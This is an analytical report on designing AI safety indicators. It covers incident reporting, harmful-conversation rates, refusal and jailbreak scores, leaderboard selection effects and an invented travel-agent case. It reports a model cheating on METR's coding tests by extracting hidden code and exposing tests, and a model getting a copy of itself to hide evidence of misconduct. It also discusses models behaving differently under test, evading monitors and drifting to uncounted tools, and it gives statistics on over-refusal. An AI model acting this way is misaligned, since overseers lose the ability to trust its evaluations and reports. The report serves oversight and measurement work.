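GovAI wants developers to report incidents during training, testing and internal use as well as after release, and to include near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The failed attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is arguably a near miss. Near misses could serve as leading measures, as they do for driverless cars, but they are easier to leave out than disasters because there may be no victim to complain. If regulators punish developers for reporting many near misses, those with the best monitoring will look the worst because they detect the most.

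*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, including the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Combining the two makes sense for AI. A mandatory rule suits serious incidents, where an outsider may be able to prove that a developer failed to report one. Reporting of near misses depends more on goodwill, because usually only the developer knows about them.

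Another GovAI proposal is to specify what data developers must preserve, which would help every later check. OpenAI could find the June break-in in August only because it still had records of the runs. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can recount older incidents, and a clean audit of the remaining logs is no evidence about the deleted ones. GovAI also wants better ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer, because the owner of a server may have detailed logs of a break-in and still not know whom to ask about it.

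GovAI proposes a safe harbour to protect developers that report early and candidly, and suggests trialling it first. A ten-day limit, like the one for American pilots who report their own mistakes, would have given OpenAI a reason to write to Australia in August rather than September. But starting the ten days only when the developer finds the incident would be risky, because developers that look less often would again benefit. Protection could be limited to developers that have reviewed their logs at agreed intervals.

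GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with access to internal messages could find out whether OpenAI spent those 29 days investigating or hoping to avoid bad publicity, which the dates alone can't show.

### Rates of harmful conversations

Most harm from a chatbot would happen in private conversations, where only the user and the developer have a record. Developers have published some rates based on real use rather than benchmark tests. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

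These rates measure how many people were in distress, but safety depends on how often ChatGPT replied to them badly. OpenAI said that an updated model fell short of its standards in such conversations 65% to 80% less often, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. OpenAI also reported that the clinicians who assessed replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so two honest checkers could get noticeably different rates from the same conversations.

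Checking a rate this low takes a very large random sample. If 0.15% of users really have such conversations, a sample of 2,000 users would contain only about three of them. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 64,000 users, and somebody would have to read a week of each user's conversations, which few users would welcome.

A cheaper method is to have software flag suspicious conversations and have people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. Suppose a developer's software flags 2,000 of a million conversations, reviewers find that 1,000 of these are harmful, and the developer publishes a rate of 0.1%. If a checker then reads 3,000 random unflagged conversations and finds none harmful, up to 0.1% of the unflagged ones could still be harmful, which is almost another 1,000. The true rate could therefore be double the published one. If the checker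 reads 30,000 and finds none harmful, the limit falls to about 100 missed conversations, and the true rate is at most about 0.11%. Most of the checking should therefore go to unflagged conversations.

OpenAI has described a more targeted search, in which it used its own models to find past conversations where the user's mood had worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This method is useful for finding breaches but would undercount them. Suppose users' moods worsen in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of these contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would cover 20 breaches and miss the other 90, or 82% of the total. It would be especially likely to miss flattery, which tends to please users.

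An outside checker should draw the sample itself rather than accept one from the developer. It should not rely on the developer's own models to judge the sample, since they may make the same mistakes as the software that produced the rate. The checker also needs to know which conversations could be sampled. OpenAI's judges saw only conversations whose users had allowed the company to use their data. If users who refuse talk about different things, even a perfect check of the rest would not give the rate for all users.

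## Accurate AI safety scores that steer effort the wrong way

A developer could pass every check on its incident counts and still put its effort into the wrong work. Three common safety scores can encourage this, and each needs a companion measure.

| Score | What it counts | What it leaves out | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful test requests that a model declines | Harmless requests that it also declines | Refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful |
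| Attack success rate | Known attack prompts that get a harmful answer | Attacks that the developer hasn't seen | Success rate of held-back and newly written attacks |
| Miles per disengagement | How far a self-driving car goes before a human takes over | How difficult the miles were | The same rate for each type of road and weather |

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. No company would release it, but a developer under pressure to raise the score can make its model refuse more. Suppose users send a model a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. One version refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while a more cautious version refuses 99% and 5%. The cautious version refuses 90 more harmful requests but also almost 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 440 for each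 extra harmful one. The refusal score rises by nine points whether the harmful requests are about making nerve gas, where the extra refusals may be worthwhile, or for insulting jokes, where they may not be.

The companion measure has to include harmless requests that look dangerous. A nurse may need to know what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and a novelist may ask how a character could poison somebody. If 2% of harmless requests look dangerous, and the model refuses half of those and none of the rest, it refuses only 1% of harmless requests overall. A tester who sampled everyday requests would see almost no problem, though the nurse and the novelist get an answer only half the time. Somebody also has to read the answers, because a model can avoid a recorded refusal by giving a vague, useless reply.

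The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests can together show whether a new version of a model is better at telling the two apart or is only more cautious. If the old version refused 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, engineers can adjust the new version until it also refuses 1% of harmless requests. If it then refuses only 90% of harmful ones, it is no better than the old version.

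Averaging a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless ones hides which of the two is lower. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones averages 97%, and so does a model with the two figures reversed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They recorded how well each defence worked alongside any reported loss of usefulness, and drew a narrower conclusion where such details were missing. It is sensible to read a developer's refusal score the same way.

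Pressure on refusal scores plausibly makes models too cautious, but a high refusal rate for harmless requests doesn't establish this. The developer may have trained the model badly, or may have decided that the caution was worth refusing some harmless requests. Better evidence would be a comparison of the model's refusal rates for the same harmless requests before and after the developer came under pressure to improve the score.

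### Attacks that the developer has already seen

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Testers try a set of jailbreaks on a model and report the share that work. Ulurmak and Kurban note that this share depends on the threat model (what the tester assumes an attacker can do), the number of attempts, who or what judges the answers, and the defences in place.

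The number of attempts can greatly change the reported attack success rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully publish either 5% or 64% for the same model. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the difference would usually be smaller, but a persistent attacker will still do better than the single-attempt rate suggests.

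The judge is often another AI model, and its mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, and the judge recognises all of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the others, the reported rate will be about 5%. Switching to a perfect judge would then cut the developer's reported rate by more than half without making the model any safer. Two test methods, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, standardise parts of this process. But Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that covers the different aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to the leading models, so comparing developers' rates is risky.

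Even with a fixed procedure, a developer can lower the attack success rate by training its model to refuse the particular prompts in the test. The figure is then correct, but the effort has gone into blocking a list that real attackers don't have to follow. Testers can check for this with a second set of attacks, much as a second maths test exposed inflated school scores. A tester could write 1,000 attacks and hold back a random 500 before anyone trains on the rest. If 2% of the known attacks and 12% of the held-back ones succeed against the finished model, it has learned to refuse the known attacks better than it has learned to resist attacks in general. Because the split was random, one set could be harder than the other only by luck.

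Held-back attacks become known once a developer has seen the results in detail, so testers need a supply of new ones. They also need people who invent new kinds of attack, because a held-back half contains only the kinds that its writers thought of. The sets also have to be large, because with 200 prompts, four successful attacks on one model and eight on another could easily be chance. Few researchers seem to check for this. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

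If a model resists known attacks better than held-back ones, its score exaggerates its resistance. The gap wouldn't establish that pressure on the score was the cause, since developers also train on old attacks because those are the ones they have. Pressure is a plausible cause in the case of attack success rates, but this is still a suspicion.

### Miles between take-overs

California used to require companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report how many miles the cars drove and how often they disengaged, meaning a human driver took over or the self-driving system switched off. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise's 12,221.

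These figures made the companies easy to rank but didn't account for how hard the driving was. A company could improve its figure by choosing easy roads, like the fleet that moved to quiet streets in the earlier example. Its figure could also get worse as its cars improved. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles in dry weather with ten take-overs. The next year they drive the same distance in dry weather with five take-overs, and also drive 50,000 miles in rain for the first time, with 25. The average falls from 10,000 miles per take-over to 5,000, although the cars need half as many take-overs in dry weather and can now drive in rain.

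According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, claimed that the reports did shift effort, with companies testing and giving demonstrations in easier places to keep their disengagements down. Vogt knew the industry well, but he also had an interest in discrediting a ranking in which his company came second to Waymo. The two published totals didn't show where anybody had driven, so they could neither confirm the shift nor rule it out.

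Vogt also said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users or as a precaution. A company could therefore improve its figure by encouraging test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make testing more dangerous even though the count was accurate. This possibility is more worrying, but there is also no evidence of it here.

The total number of miles is also incomplete. The San Francisco transport authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* explains that companies had to report the miles they drove in testing but not in commercial service. Reported miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo had moved more of its cars from testing into service. If the cars that leave testing are the best ones, the state's average will get worse even though every car drives as well as before.

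In 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary take-overs. Companies must now report a take-over only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from driving reliably. Industry had asked for this change. It should remove companies' reason to discourage drivers from taking over as a precaution, but someone now has to judge whether each take-over was a response to a failure. If that person works for the company, misreporting becomes easier, because a precaution and a failure may be hard to tell apart afterwards.

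The department's stated reason also doesn't concern easy miles, and companies can improve the new count by driving them just as they could the old one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists other measures that companies have to report, including hard braking, cars that get stuck, collisions and miles travelled. These are useful alongside the count, and would be more useful if companies split all of them by road type, weather and time of day.

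Perren and colleagues, the British researchers who recommended leading measures for driverless vehicles, took a more favourable view of disengagements and included them among the measures that a regulator could start recording immediately. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they had in mind vehicles already in service, where a disengagement may mean that the car can't continue its journey. They also wanted to know whether the car had then reached a safe state, such as stopping at the side of the road. Ten disengagements that end in a safe stop are less alarming than three that leave a car in the middle of a junction.

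Regulators can't avoid the problem by waiting for deaths, because deaths are too rare. Perren and colleagues cite a calculation that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. A regulator can check whether a more frequent event, such as a disengagement, is a good substitute by examining a sample of the recorded cases. In Perren and colleagues' illustration, 10% of the events are collisions, 60% are near misses and 30% are false alarms, so the measure provides seven times as much information about risk as collisions alone. If the other 90% were all false alarms, it would provide no more information than collisions alone.

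### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also mislead people with correct scores by choosing which ones to publish. The best-documented dispute over this involves capability scores rather than safety scores. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

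Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

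Scores vary by chance, so the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. This is true, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose among those scores will choose the highest.

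Estimates differ on how much a company gains by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues summarised their simulation inconsistently. In one place they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes.

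The number of votes explains much of the difference. With a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve the margin, and the best of 50 copies would then score about 11 points too high, which matches LMArena's estimate. So luck can move a model up several places on the leaderboard when there are few votes, but it matters much less when there are many.

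*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note in LMArena's defence, points out that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. If a company tests ten versions and releases the one that is truly best, the site has worked as it should. The note also argues that the effect of luck fades as users vote on the released model. That is right, but it fades slowly unless the old votes are discarded. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, adding 3,000 new votes still leaves it about five points too high.

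This is a borderline case under the definitions used for the other indicators. Recalculating the published score from the same votes would give the same number, so it is not misreporting if the rule is to report "the score of the model that the company released". But readers will naturally take the score as an estimate of how the model would do in a new round of voting, and that estimate is too high. Detecting the error would take an independent sample of votes rather than an audit of the original ones.

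A safety score can go wrong in the same way. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the developer tests each with 200 prompts. The best result will typically be five or six successes, or 2.5% to 3%. If the developer publishes that result, it accurately records a real test but understates the risk by almost half. A new test of the released version would probably give about 5%. Readers can also protect themselves by asking how many versions were tested and how many tests were run.

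Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena answered that any provider could test several versions, that large companies test more because they build more, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. The writer and programmer Simon Willison was dissatisfied with its first reply. He thinks hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the system and deprives the public of useful evidence about how well they build models.

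The site has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows companies to test several unreleased versions of a model, and only they receive the results. If a company then releases one of those versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score, but outsiders still can't see how many versions a company discarded.

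### Training a model to please the voters

A company can also tailor a model to a leaderboard's voters. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena was not the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. The votes were real, but readers would have assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. Arena now makes companies confirm in writing that a model they test shortly before release is identical to the one they will release.

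Singh and colleagues tested how much a company could gain by training on the site's data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an OpenAI model judging. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

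| Share of training examples from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU served as a companion measure here. The copies got much better at the site's kind of question but no better at general knowledge. The small falls on MMLU may be chance, since the copy with the most data from the site scored higher on it than the copy with 30% site data. MMLU is also an imperfect companion measure, because a model could have become more helpful in conversation without learning new facts.

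LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes, so the doubled win rate doesn't show that a model would climb the leaderboard as much. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained a model this way. Still, the controlled experiment shows that training can raise an AI score without a matching gain elsewhere, and a developer could raise a safety score the same way by training on known jailbreaks.

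The two sides also disagree about whether such training is a harm. The Decoder quotes LMArena's view that helping models to suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is correct if the purpose is to please the people who vote, but Singh and colleagues found that the site's users are not typical of people who rely on AI. Developers are probably over-represented, and a set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Voters may also prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, and training for their votes would then neglect accuracy, as Wang and Huang's model of AI training predicts. User preferences are a poor basis for a safety indicator, which needs to measure how well users are protected.

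### One test with three results

In all these cases, people respond to the pressure by choosing what to train, test or publish, but the AI system can respond as well. METR, a non-profit research group that tests advanced AI models, found an example in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Task length is the time a person would need, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

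GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The evaluation result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

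| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how the rule for counting cheating can change a model's horizon even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person about 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time and its horizon is below 16 hours. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, it succeeds in three out of six and its horizon is about 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is longer.

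None of the rules measures ability cleanly. Counting cheating as failure will underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it could leave a set of attempts that is too easy, because models may cheat most on the hardest tasks. METR also lost all its data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

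When a long horizon is a sign of danger, the standard method makes models that cheat more look safer, because cheating shortens their horizon and so makes them look less capable. It would be better to publish the cheating rate beside the horizon, along with the estimates under the other rules. METR gave all three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

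All three figures also depend on METR recognising the cheating. Each undetected case counts as an honest success, which makes the 11.3-hour figure too high. Under a rule that treats cheating as failure, a model that hides its cheating therefore makes the figure false even when its publishers are honest.

METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and did not reach the level at which OpenAI's own rules would treat it as a critical risk for improving AI systems without human help. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

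### Models that behave differently when they are tested

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that the model behaved better because of the test, though it doesn't prove that it did.

Training can produce a similar problem. Many developers use a monitor, software that reads a model's output and flags misconduct. If a developer then trains the model to avoid flags, the model may learn to behave better or to misbehave in ways that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of incidents in one version of a model and flags 80. If it flags only 20 in the next version, incidents may have fallen from 100 to 25, or there may still be 100, of which the monitor now catches only 20%.

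Honest staff would not notice the difference, because they would record what the test or the monitor showed them. An auditor who compared their records with the model's answers would find that they matched. Repeating the test would not help much either, as the Volkswagen case showed.

Sampled deployment traffic is more likely to reveal the problem, because real requests contain fewer signs of a test. Suppose a developer finds no misconduct in 3,000 test tasks, so the rate there is probably below 0.1%, and then finds 12 cases in a random sample of 3,000 real tasks, a rate of 0.4%. The real tasks may be harder, so the developer can run copies of them in the test environment. If the misconduct disappears there, the model is probably responding to the test.

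METR gives some support for looking beyond tests. OpenAI's monitoring of the models its own staff used found relevant incidents, which OpenAI shared, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. That inference is not very strong, because catching clumsy concealment is little evidence that OpenAI could catch careful concealment. METR recognises part of this problem. It says it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that no test before release can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

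Deployment samples can fail too, because a model that hides misconduct from a monitor may also hide it from the people who read the sample. Reviewers should therefore compare the model's account of what it did with records it can't change, such as the logs of the servers it used. OpenAI had also avoided training its model against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and METR counts this among the company's good practices. The same restraint would protect other checks. A developer can train against some monitors if it keeps at least one only for measurement and runs it on enough traffic to notice when the others have stopped working.

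## A worked example of indicators for a deployed AI agent

In this invented example, a travel company runs an AI agent that answers customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. In its safety case, the company claims that the agent takes fewer than one serious unauthorised action per 100,000 sessions, where a session is one complete customer conversation. In a month with 2,000,000 sessions, that means fewer than 20 such actions. The company reports 12, or 0.6 per 100,000. Its board has agreed to launch the agent in more countries as long as the rate stays below 1 per 100,000, which puts pressure on the figure.

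### What the company counts

Nobody can check the claim until the company has defined "serious" and "unauthorised". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how missing definitions hindered a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the argument, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" included the tools that people connect to it.

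The travel company's counting rule covers actions that the customer didn't ask for or that the company's policies forbid, if they cost somebody at least £500, disclose personal data or cancel a trip. Each affected session counts once, on the date of the action. The rule covers only the company's own booking and payment tools, because those tools record every action.

The word "unauthorised" still leaves room for argument. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, a manager could say that it was authorised to issue refunds and leave the case out of the count. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents. In 27 of them the agent left its scope. In 25 it acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong recipient or amount, and in another 27 it took a drastic step that a person would have needed someone to confirm. A company that counted only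 the first kind might have missed the other 52, so the travel company decides to count all three.

### Checking the reported 12

Even if the log is complete, the reported figure only narrowly supports the claim. If the true rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, an average month would have 20 incidents. By chance, about 4% of months would have 12 or fewer, and about 7% would have 13 or fewer. Under the common standard of accepting a 5% risk of error, 12 is the highest count that supports the claim, so the count would no longer support it if the log had missed a single incident.

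The company therefore looks for incidents outside its log. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should review sources such as media reports and social media, and tell users how to report incidents. The code wouldn't apply to a travel company that uses somebody else's model, but its advice would still be useful.

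Reviewers who haven't seen the log read the month's complaints and find 8 incidents that meet the counting rule. Four of them are already in the log. The company now knows of 12 + 8 − 4 = 16 different incidents, so its published 12 was false. The overlap between the two sources gives an estimate of the total, including incidents that neither source contains:

12 × 8 / 4 = 24

That is 1.2 per 100,000, which is above the limit. The log appears to contain only half of the incidents.

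Health researchers use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease official figures miss. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* applies it to sudden weakness in children that can be a sign of polio. In one Italian region, routine surveillance found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, while the estimate from two sources was 3.84. The World Health Organization expects a good surveillance system to find at least 1 per 100,000, so there too the reported and estimated rates fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

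### How uncertain the estimate is

With so few incidents, a single match can change whether the estimate is within the limit. If the reviewers had matched five incidents instead of four, the estimate would have been 12 × 8 / 5, or about 19, which is within the limit. With three matches, it would have been 32. The reviewers should therefore check doubtful matches, such as a refund that appears under two slightly different amounts, before anyone calculates the total.

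Statisticians often use a slightly different formula for small samples. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which estimates how many infections two sources missed, adds 1 to each figure and subtracts 1 at the end:

(12 + 1) × (8 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1 = 22.4

The same study's formula for the margin of error gives a range from 13 to 32. The company already knows of 16 incidents, so the range narrows to between 16 and 32, or 0.8 to 1.6 per 100,000.

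This formula can underestimate the total when both sources miss most cases. According to *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators*, a study of how to count fish in streams, the estimate is about 30% too low on average if there are 100 fish and each survey catches a tenth of them. The travel company's two sources seem to contain about a half and a third of the incidents, and at those shares the error is below 1%.

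A larger error could come from the way incidents reached the log. Suppose two of the four shared incidents were in the log only because support staff had added them after a customer complained. The company's own monitoring would then have found 10 incidents, 2 of which were also among the complaints, and the estimate would be 10 × 8 / 2 = 40. The log should therefore record how the company learned of each incident.

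| Evidence that the company relies on | Incidents in the month | Per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The log alone | 12 | 0.6 |
| All known incidents | 16 | 0.8 |
| Small-sample estimate, with its range | 22 (16 to 32) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| Simple estimate from the overlap | 24 | 1.2 |
| Simple estimate, if two shared incidents came from complaints | 40 | 2.0 |

The range also leaves out incidents that could not have appeared in either source. If the agent sends one guest's passport details to the wrong hotel, the guest may never know, and the company's monitor may not flag the message because it looks ordinary. The company could ask hotels to report such messages, which would give it a third source.

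The evidence no longer supports the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If the company waited for certainty and every month had the same numbers, the lower end of the range would take about a year to pass 1 per 100,000. By then the agent would have caused nearly 300 serious incidents.

### How many sessions a random sample needs

Random sampling doesn't depend on the log or on customers noticing a problem, but serious incidents are so rare that the sample has to be very large. If auditors read 30,000 random sessions and find no incidents, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. This estimate uses the rule that after n checks that find nothing, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

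The auditors will also probably find nothing, whether or not the claim is true. If the true rate is 0.6 per 100,000, they will find nothing in a sample of 30,000 84% of the time. If the rate is 1.2, they will find nothing 70% of the time. The sample could reveal a much higher rate, such as 20 per 100,000, but it can hardly distinguish an agent that meets the claim from one that doesn't.

To show that the rate is at most 1 per 100,000, the auditors would need about 300,000 clean sessions, which would take 10,000 hours to read at two minutes each. If the true rate were 0.6 per 100,000, a sample of that size would contain 1.8 incidents on average and would be clean only 17% of the time. Even a perfect count of all 2,000,000 sessions would come to 12 or fewer only 58% of the time at that rate. One month is too short to show reliably that such an agent meets the limit, so the company should judge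 the claim over several months.

The company can reduce the reading by concentrating on sessions where serious harm was possible. Suppose the agent moved money, cancelled a booking or sent out personal data in only 5% of sessions, or 100,000 a month. If the auditors read 15,000 of these at random and find no incidents, there could still be up to 1 incident per 5,000 such sessions, or 20 a month. That gives the same limit of 1 per 100,000 sessions overall, with 500 hours of reading instead of 10,000.

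This works only if the other 95% of sessions were harmless. The company identifies risky sessions from its own tools' records, so it will miss any session in which the agent made a payment another way.

### Actions that move outside the count

The agent also has a web browser, which it uses to deal with small hotels that aren't connected to the company's booking system. The counting rule leaves out actions taken in the browser. Suppose the browser's share of the agent's actions rises from 3% to 15% in the six months after the board's promise. Even if the log were complete and correct, the rate would describe a smaller part of the agent's work.

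The effect on safety depends on how risky browser actions are. Suppose the agent takes 10 million actions a month, and the 9.7 million in the counted tools cause 24 serious incidents. When the browser's share reaches 15%, the counted tools handle 8.5 million actions and, at the same risk per action, cause 21 incidents. If browser actions are four times as risky, perhaps because they have no confirmation step, incidents in the browser rise from 3 to 15. The total rises from 27 to 36 while the count falls from 24 to 21.

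The shift may have nothing to do with the board's promise. The company may have signed up more small hotels, or a fault in the booking system may have made the browser the only way to finish some tasks. But engineers may have moved awkward tasks to the browser because nobody counts them there. Or, if the developers trained the agent to finish tasks quickly, it may have learned to avoid the tools that make it wait for confirmation, without anyone intending it.

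The company can find out whether the agent needs the browser by switching it off in a random 1% of sessions. If the agent still completes almost all of its tasks, it was using the browser mostly for convenience. If it fails at many bookings with small hotels, the browser is necessary and the company has to count what happens in it. To look for the effect of pressure, the company can check which kinds of task moved to the browser. A shift concentrated in large refunds, which cause many of the counted incidents, would be more suspicious than one spread across all tasks.

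The company could also make the browser's share part of the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates for safety cases, including claims that hold only under stated limits, such as a fixed list of tools. The travel company could claim a rate below 1 per 100,000 only while at least 95% of the agent's actions go through counted tools. With the browser's share at 15%, that condition would have failed and the company could no longer have relied on the claim, however low the rate was.

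Adding the browser to the counting rule is better in the long term, but it will raise the published rate even if the agent hasn't changed. The company should publish the rate under both rules for a few months so that readers can tell how much of the rise comes from the new rule.

### Six indicators and their checks

Ratiu and colleagues point out that the safety standard for autonomous products that defines safety performance indicators doesn't allow a set of indicators that only record past harm. The travel company therefore adds measures that could give an earlier warning.

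One indicator is how often the agent's controls work. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) recommends measuring both how often a self-driving car's fallback systems are needed and how often they succeed. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 serious unauthorised actions a month and a confirmation step is meant to stop 99% of them. Ten get through, within the limit of 20. If the step stops only 90%, 100 get through. The company can test this by planting unauthorised requests and counting how many the controls stop.

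The number of actions that a control blocks is less informative. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes software that checks AI agents' behaviour, distinguishes block rates from error rates. If the share of blocked actions doubles, the agent may be attempting more harmful actions or the software may be blocking more harmless ones. An independent reviewer has to judge a sample of blocked and allowed actions to find out which.

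The rate of human take-overs needs a carefully chosen denominator. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines one rate per task and another per step. Suppose sessions take five steps and staff take over once in 1% of them. After an update, sessions take ten steps and staff take over once in 1.5% of them. The rate per session rose by half, but the rate per step fell by a quarter. Customers experience whole sessions, so the company uses the rate per session. This also prevents it from improving the figure by splitting the same work into smaller steps.

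The company also tracks how much of the agent's work it can observe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools. An outsider with access could disprove that claim by finding one unmonitored deployment, but complete coverage doesn't measure how many problems the monitors catch.

| Indicator | How it could be false | Check on the figure | How it could look good while safety falls | Check on behaviour | Owner and frequency |
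|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions | Staff omit incidents or call them minor | Match the log with customer reports | Actions move to uncounted tools | Track the share of actions in uncounted tools | Head of risk, monthly |
| Share of actions in uncounted tools | Staff list a tool as counted though it keeps no records | Compare with network records | The share stays low but the riskiest tasks move | Read a random sample of these actions | Security team, weekly |
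| Share of planted unauthorised actions that controls stop | Testers repeat a failed test and report only the pass | Have an outsider keep the list of tests | Engineers adjust the controls to familiar tests | Use new tests each time | Security testers, monthly and before each update |
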